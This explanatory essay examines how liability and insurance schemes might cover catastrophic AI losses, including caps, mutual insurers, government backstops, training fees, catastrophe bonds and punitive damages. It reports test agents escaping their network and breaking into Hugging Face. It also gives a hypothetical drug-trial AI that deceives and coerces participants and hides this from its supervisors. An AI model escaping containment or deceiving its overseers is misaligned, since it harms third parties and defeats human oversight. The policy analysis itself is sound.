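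A cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so a patient harmed by the missing records can sue the developer for the full loss. Anthropic has also told investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is unclear whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product or a service. This could decide who pays, because American courts often hold makers strictly liable for defective products, while someone suing over a service usually has to prove negligence.

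### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that they had escaped from their own network by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face was the most obvious victim, since a company has to investigate a break-in and secure its systems. Its users would be victims too if the agents reached their private data. The total cost doesn't appear to be public.

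Both companies' insurance policies are private, but the usual terms of such policies suggest where each loss might fall:

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's investigation, repairs and lost business | Hugging Face's cyber policy | The deductible, or an AI exclusion |
| Claims by Hugging Face's users | Hugging Face's cyber policy | Users may be unable to prove harm |
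| Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI | OpenAI's professional liability policy | It usually covers work for customers, and this was an internal test |
| Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI | OpenAI's general liability policy | It usually excludes damage to data |
| OpenAI's own investigation and delays | OpenAI's cyber policy | The agents broke out of OpenAI's network, not into it |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI's directors | OpenAI's directors' and officers' policy | A broad cyber or technology exclusion |

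A policy written for AI might not help OpenAI either. Bloomberg Law warns that some of these policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and an attack on another company would be hard to fit within any declared purpose.

If Hugging Face's insurer paid a claim, it could normally try to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI would be in a weaker position than most developers because it was also the deployer, so it couldn't blame a careless customer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. OpenAI was both. But his remark isn't a court ruling, and an insurer might still have to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

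It is unknown whether either company made an insurance claim or whether OpenAI paid Hugging Face anything. Companies seldom announce claims and often settle them in private, so the lack of news doesn't mean there was no claim.

### Whether rich developers need insurance

If the intrusion cost tens of millions of dollars, OpenAI could have paid for it without insurance. Anthropic is in a similar position, with $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The copyright settlement was about 1% of that amount. Anthropic's listing then raised about $107 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to founders who sold shares (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)).

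Large companies often have good reason not to insure losses they can afford, since premiums usually exceed expected claims. A developer that pays its own claims also has no moral hazard. So for losses of a few billion dollars, OpenAI's low insurance limit isn't a sign that victims would go unpaid or that OpenAI has too little reason to be careful.

That argument weakens for larger losses, because much of a developer's money may be gone by the time victims claim it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Most of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose a disaster bankrupts a developer that has $200 billion left and owes $300 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. If victims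 and suppliers rank equally, the victims receive $100 billion, a third of what they are owed. Suppliers could reduce their claims by renting the computers to somebody else, but perhaps not if the disaster had put customers off AI. The developer couldn't easily raise money by selling new shares, because its share price would have collapsed.

The part of the risk that falls on the public can be large even if such a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a loss above $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in size is ten times less likely. Counting losses up to $10 trillion, the expected loss is about $102 million a year. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the loss would divide:

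| Money available for victims | Developer's share | Public's share |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $63 million a year | $39 million a year |
| $50 billion | $49 million a year | $53 million a year |

A $300 million policy would cover only about $3 million a year of the developer's share. The public's share comes entirely from disasters larger than the developer's available money, which happen once in 20,000 years in the first row and once in 5,000 in the second. This is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale, because the developer doesn't pay for the public's share and so has too little reason to prevent those disasters.

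Investors judge a developer's risks from outside, and Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. But someone who paid $83 for a share can't lose more than $83, however much harm the company does, and a lender can't lose more than it lent. Thezvi observes that if AI killed everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Investors therefore have no financial reason to care about further harm once a disaster has wiped out their investment.

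## Proposals for insuring catastrophic AI losses

Insurers won't sell the largest developers enough cover for a catastrophe, and a developer's own money might be gone before victims could claim it. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to close this gap. The proposals differ in where the money comes from, when it arrives and how far it goes:

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Up to | Above that |
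|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | A mutual or pool, out of developers' premiums | After the disaster | About $2 billion or more per developer | The developer's own assets |
| Layered backstop | Insurers and developers first, then the government | After the disaster | A ceiling that lawmakers would set | Victims, unless lawmakers vote for more |
| Government indemnity | The government, which charges developers fees | After the disaster | What the government can afford | Victims |
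| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | When a defined trigger occurs | $350–500 million at first, for five developers | The developer's own assets |
| Punitive damages | The developer | After a smaller accident | What the developer can afford | Nothing, since the damages don't pay for the disaster |
| Advance payments | The developer | Before any harm | The expected harm | Nothing |

### Compulsory cover for a few developers

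Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance is the most detailed. Only the few companies building the most advanced models would have to buy liability cover, and only for catastrophes that the law names. The insurer couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or widespread breakdowns among AI agents. Each policy would have a limit of about $2 billion or more. A developer couldn't use an insurer it owns (a captive), and the insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.

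Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that he thinks would achieve little. It would require many developers and deployers to insure against many kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million, and would accept captives and weakly rated insurers. Several insurers would compete to sell these policies, and some might charge too little to win customers. With so little at stake on each policy, most would wait for claims instead of studying how disasters happen, and they would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest companies would use their own captives, while smaller ones would pay market prices.

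The narrow mandate, by contrast, requires a product that hardly anyone sells. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05–0.5%. He expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. If one did sell a $2 billion policy at the same rates, the premium would be $120–200 million a year.

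Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when the ordinary market fails. He expects this pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, so the prospect of it should push developers towards forming a mutual.

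Suppose five developers form a mutual, and each has a 1-in-100 chance a year of a $2 billion claim. They put in $400 million each, which covers one claim. If they refill the fund equally after a claim, the developer at fault pays $400 million and its rivals together pay $1.6 billion. Each member therefore has a strong reason to inspect the others. The chance of two or more claims in a year is only about 1 in 1,000 if the failures are independent. But if all five relied on the same faulty safeguard and failed together, they would owe $10 billion, and the mutual would not have spread the losses, because each member would in effect pay its own claim.

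AI developers may also find it harder to police one another through a mutual than reactor owners did. Most American utilities in 1979 had their own territories, so they didn't lose customers by sharing safety lessons. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan to the mutual could learn a rival's secrets. All the members might also prefer lax rules that let them keep racing. Trout considers a mutual independent enough because no single member controls its board, but that doesn't help if most of the board wants lax rules.

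The premium would be a weak incentive by itself. If the safest developer paid 6% and the riskiest 10%, the difference would be $80 million a year, which is about ten hours' worth of what Anthropic has to pay for purchases and leases over 12 months. The power to refuse cover would matter far more. A developer that had to be insured and couldn't use a captive would have to stop work if the insurer turned it down, so the insurer would in effect be issuing licences. Trout doesn't want AI development to halt just because no cover is available, and an insurer that knew the government agreed would find it hard to refuse anyone.

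#### Whether the mandate protects large firms

A start-up that had raised $500 million would spend almost a third of it on a $160 million premium. For Anthropic, the same premium would be about 0.1% of its cash and short-term investments. Trout accepts that a mandate could therefore protect the leading companies from competitors, but he argues that barring captives helps smaller firms, because the largest companies would have to join the common insurer instead of leaving the others to find cover alone. He also suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. A company with a tenth of the activity might carry $200 million of cover and pay a $16 million premium.

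That would make the mandate affordable, but a small company with few customers could still build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) instead proposes that the required cover rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would match cover to risk more closely, but it would also stop some small companies from releasing dangerous models. That is a drawback, but it is also a reason for the rule if the company couldn't pay for the harm.

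#### Liability and the cap

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argued that compulsory insurance does little if developers can escape liability. They made this argument to a Californian group that had suggested insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

In his 2024 work on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed making developers strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. As in the nuclear scheme, only one company, the developer in this case, would be liable, and the law would cap what it owed. He thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work but wouldn't make them much more careful.

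Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers need a financial reason to find out. He thinks a liability cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. A $200 billion cap would make no difference to a developer that couldn't pay more than that. Weil's objection would be stronger against a much lower cap, which would protect money the developer could have paid to victims.

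### Estimating a disaster in advance

Schwarcz and Wolff's research on cyber insurance suggests that insurers would struggle to price AI risks one company at a time. Trout accepts this, but points out that a government agency would face the same difficulty, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. An insurer can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. For example, it could refuse to cover an agent that has no protection against hidden instructions in the web pages it reads.

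Insurers could also practise estimating losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as they already do for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the US Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate the claims they would face and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

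All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion, while the terrorism programme stops paying at $100 billion. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run.

The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost, but a premium also depends on how likely the disaster is. If an AI disaster would cost $300 billion, the expected loss is $30 million a year at an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 and $3 billion at 1 in 100. Carpenter and colleagues hope that underwriting will lead insurers to give less weight to the least plausible disasters, but asking insurers to assume that a disaster has happened doesn't test whether it is plausible. The exercise would still show insurers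 which of their policies would pay for the same event, which they learned too late in September 2001.

One AI disaster might also trigger others in ways that no single scenario captures. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that many of the resulting losses, such as those from a large cyberattack, would be familiar to insurers whether or not AI had caused them.

### The government as the last layer

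In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover the rarest and largest disasters. He draws on American insurance programmes for crops, floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He hopes to avoid rigid safety rules and licences that depend on predicting what a model will do.

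The middle layer, which shares recurring losses across the industry, is the least convincing. Ordinary insurers can learn to price these losses, and sharing them would make each developer pay partly for its rivals' mistakes. A pool is more useful for large, rare losses, because they are too big for one company and its rivals would have a reason to watch it if they shared the bill. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* follows that pattern. Private insurers would pay first, then the industry, and the government would cover the rest.

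CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a backstop but put it in place in stages. First, companies would report AI incidents to a national database, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses can no longer insure. Without this information, CSIS argues, Congress would set up the backstop "in the dark". CSIS models the backstop on the nuclear law in one place and on the terrorism programme in another. The terrorism programme pays automatically, while the nuclear law leaves losses above its cap to a vote in Congress.

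The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is growing. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But even if nobody ever claims on it, a free government guarantee may let a developer borrow more cheaply, and the developer may then take on more risk.

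#### Moral hazard from the backstop

How much moral hazard a backstop creates depends on the size of loss at which it starts. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth $5 million a year to it. A backstop that protects the public against losses above $100 billion doesn't change that figure, so it creates no new moral hazard. If the backstop starts at $16 billion and the developer owes nothing above that, the precaution is worth only $800,000 a year to the developer.

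Public money should therefore cover only losses beyond what the developer can pay. Unless the government charges for this protection, the developer still ignores nine tenths of the precaution's benefit, as it did without the backstop.

Trout's main reply to the moral hazard objection is that the government already provides an unacknowledged backstop. It can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry fail, and developers may be counting on this. If the government offers the backstop openly, it can demand a fee and safety measures in return. This is a good argument for charging developers, but it doesn't show that a cheap backstop would be better than none. Trout recognises that a badly designed one could simply subsidise risk.

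*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) doubts that a government backstop is politically likely yet, because no AI disaster has forced governments to act. The terrorism programme fits this view because it followed the attacks of 2001, but Congress passed the nuclear law before any serious accident at a US commercial reactor. Unlike the utilities of the 1950s, AI developers are building without such protection, so Congress is under less pressure to offer it and could ask for more in return.

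#### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters that private insurers can't, and charge developers directly for that coverage. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, for example, the fee would be about $100 million.

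A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know things that outsiders don't, would estimate the probabilities. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to get honest answers. Experts give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

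Suppose 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but the group predicted that only 20% would. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70% gave and the group predicted 80% would give, scores about −0.13. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

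A developer would still want to report a low risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests leaving out the developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, and making sure that most of those surveyed are independent experts. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks, and the independent majority would have to outweigh that too. The scoring method also rewards honest answers even when they are wrong, so it can't reveal a mistaken belief that nearly all the experts share. Trout says the method needs more testing.

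The government once based the fee it charged nuclear plants for indemnity on their maximum power, so an owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. An AI fee based only on computing power would similarly discourage large training runs without rewarding developers that took better precautions. The survey would therefore need to cover each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its models.

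The fees would help pay for safety research. Under a method called quadratic financing, the total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This favours research that several companies find useful. But companies might also trade contributions to each other's projects to collect the public money, so Trout's proposal would need rules against that.

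### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

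A bond's money is in place before a disaster, which avoids the risk that an insurer will be unable to pay, but this security is expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10–14%, enough to cover that loss plus four to six times as much. Only 14 to 20 cents of each dollar that developers paid would cover expected losses. Trout thinks insurers might charge less, at 6–10%.

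If five developers each paid $10 million a year, those payments would fund the bond coupons for $350–500 million of cover. With government mandates and more confident investors, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. At $5 billion, it would cover only 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

The contract has to define what releases the money, and there are several options:

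| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Pays for harm that the developer caused | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs | Pays quickly | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a threshold | Avoids arguing over which company was at fault | Weakens each developer's reason to be careful |

A catastrophe bond for AI could pay out when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold, an example given by AI Frontiers. A bond with that trigger would pay nothing if a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, because the chatbot would not have gained access to any resources, but it might pay in full if an AI escaped and did no damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counts this mismatch between payouts and losses, known as basis risk, among the main weaknesses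 of catastrophe bonds for AI. One compromise is to set the money aside when the event occurs and pay it out only after a court confirms that the developer is liable, though victims would have to wait for the ruling.

Hurricanes rarely affect share prices, but an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall just as the bond lost its value. Investors could bet against those shares to protect themselves, but they would want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

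AI Frontiers would encourage safety by raising or lowering each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its precautions. Even a 50% surcharge on a $10 million coupon would be only $5 million, so the audits behind the index would probably influence developers more than the price. AI Frontiers also suggests that if the bonds don't sell at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers assume. But investors might also stay away because they don't understand the trigger or don't want another investment that falls with technology shares.

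### Punitive damages for near misses

Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI killed everyone, there would be no one left to sue. Even a disaster that left most people alive could exceed what the developer, its insurers and the government could pay. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer had been running a much larger risk.

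In Weil's example, an AI system that manages a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, causing $100,000 of damage to each, so the developers and deployers would ordinarily owe $10 million. Weil would have the court also charge them for the disaster that might have happened, because they couldn't have been confident that a deceptive system would do no worse.

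The charge is the probability of the disaster multiplied by its cost. If deploying the system had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the court would add $10 million, doubling the award. Weil's own estimate is a 0.2% chance, which would add $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant. The second charge is 200 times the first, and the jury would have to choose between the two estimates.

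Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, stated or not. Weil also argues that a jury would know more than a regulator deciding before the system was in use, because the accident would show how the system fails. This second point is fair about deception, which an accident can expose, but it helps less in estimating what fraction of deceptive systems would cause a catastrophe, since nobody has seen one do so.

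The charge also has to account for near misses that never reach a court. Suppose ten developers deploy similar systems, each with $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and only one has an accident that leads to a lawsuit. If that developer pays $2 billion, each developer's expected payment is only $200 million. To make them bear the full risk, the court would have to charge $20 billion in the one case it hears. An award that large could bankrupt a smaller developer, making it judgment-proof for near misses as well as catastrophes.

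American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the victim's loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this, and prefers legislation because developers need to know the rule before an accident. Some states, including California and New York, also don't let insurance pay punitive damages. They would have to allow it to give insurers a reason to reduce the larger risk.

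Trout objects that the idea would stretch punitive damages so far that it might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that smaller accidents that indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to identify. He also argues that courts' estimates would vary widely and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of building safer systems. He prefers a fee that every developer pays in advance. The fee is more predictable, but the government would have to set it without the evidence that an accident provides. The government could combine the two approaches by using courts' findings about near misses to correct the fee.

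A more serious danger is that developers would learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the drug trial, a filter that blocked dishonest messages to participants might stop the lawsuits while leaving the system just as likely to deceive its supervisors. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He would make the charge depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk, so that courts charge the most for accidents that have the same cause as a possible catastrophe. His method also fails if a catastrophe comes without any smaller accident first. He considers this a real limit but sees no strong reason to expect a catastrophe to happen that way.

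Weil still favours this combination of measures. According to Harvard College (2026), the framework for his talk there in February included punitive damages, strict liability, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Paying people before a disaster

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay people in advance for the risk imposed on them. People would receive the money while they could still use it, without having to wait for an accident or prove in court who had caused it.

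If each life is valued at $10 million, the $80 billion yearly charge for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to $10 for each person on Earth. A developer that could afford $1 billion a year would be allowed to impose only about a 1 in 80 million chance of extinction. For a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would owe $10,000 a year per person, or $80 trillion in total, which no company could pay. Charging developers for the full risk would therefore be almost the same as banning any system that experts thought had a serious chance of killing everyone.

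The main objection is that nobody knows the probability, and the payment depends almost entirely on it. An estimate of 1 in 80 million would let the developer go ahead, while an estimate of 1 in 1,000 would stop it. A survey like Trout's could supply a figure, but experts disagree so much about extinction that the result might depend mainly on whom the government invited. Supporters could reply that if a developer can't persuade a panel of independent experts that the risk is tiny, it shouldn't be imposing that risk on others. This is the argument for banning a system until someone shows that it is safe, with a required payment added.

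Paying people also wouldn't mean they had consented. Somebody who thought $10 was far too little couldn't return the money and avoid the risk, and people not yet born would receive nothing. With an annual payment, everyone would at least know that a company was putting them at risk, and they could press their governments to forbid it.

### Harms that no court can trace

Liability and the insurance that depends on it require someone to show who caused the harm, which will be impossible for some effects of AI. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system too early that causes harm. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would hold it liable. The harm from political disinformation is also hard to trace and to value. Trout likewise accepts that insurance can do little about harms spread thinly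 over many people.

Some of the other proposals avoid this problem. A training fee or an advance payment is due before any harm occurs, so no one has to trace the harm afterwards. An industry-wide bond pays out even if no one identifies the company at fault, although someone must still decide that AI caused the loss. Where no payment would work, Weil would use direct rules, such as rules on publishing powerful models, along with subsidies for safety research.

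### Private rules and public ones

A dedicated insurer might write the industry's safety rules, hire the best inspectors and leave the government with little expertise of its own. Trout says this objection needs a separate paper. He replies that private rules often work best when the government might step in, and that governments can adopt rules that insurers have tested, as American states did with boiler standards. The objection is strongest if lawmakers treat compulsory cover as a substitute for regulation. They could reduce the danger by requiring the insurer to send its inspection reports to a public agency.

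The government could also share information with the insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that private evaluators could not produce some assessments of how much an AI model would help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the government shared its conclusions, the insurer could use them to set prices without seeing the secret information behind those conclusions.

Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability, since that would reduce claims without making anyone safer. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. But that finding comes from a market with many insurers. An AI mutual would represent all the leading developers, and they would share its interest in limiting liability.

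The recent American measures that supporters of these proposals cite would mainly supply information, which an insurer would need under any of the schemes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires major developers to report their safeguards. Trout notes that an earlier California bill would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also includes incident reporting.

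China has gone further in using insurance as national policy, but for a different purpose. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that, according to CSIS, aim to help businesses adopt AI faster. The guidelines name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot projects in three regions. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already covers copyright, likeness and reputation claims arising from AI-generated content.
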